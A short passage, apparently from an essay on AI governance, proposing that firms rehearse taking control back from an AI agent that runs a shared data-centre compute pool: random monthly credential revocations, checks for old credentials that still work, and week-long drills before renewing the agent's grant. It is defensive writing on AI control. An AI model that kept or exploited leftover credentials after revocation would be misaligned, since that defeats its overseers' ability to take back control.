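The firms can make taking the power back less disruptive by practising. On one random day each month, the data centre could cancel the agent's credentials and run the pool on the caretaker rule. The firms would find out how long the switch takes, which jobs run late and whether any old credentials still work. Reid and colleagues also suggest leaving a share of decisions to people, which would keep staff in practice between drills. A single day won't reveal problems that build up slowly, so the firms should hold a week-long drill before they renew each grant. If B would lose a customer during that week, it should move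 that customer's work to compute it controls before voting on the renewal.
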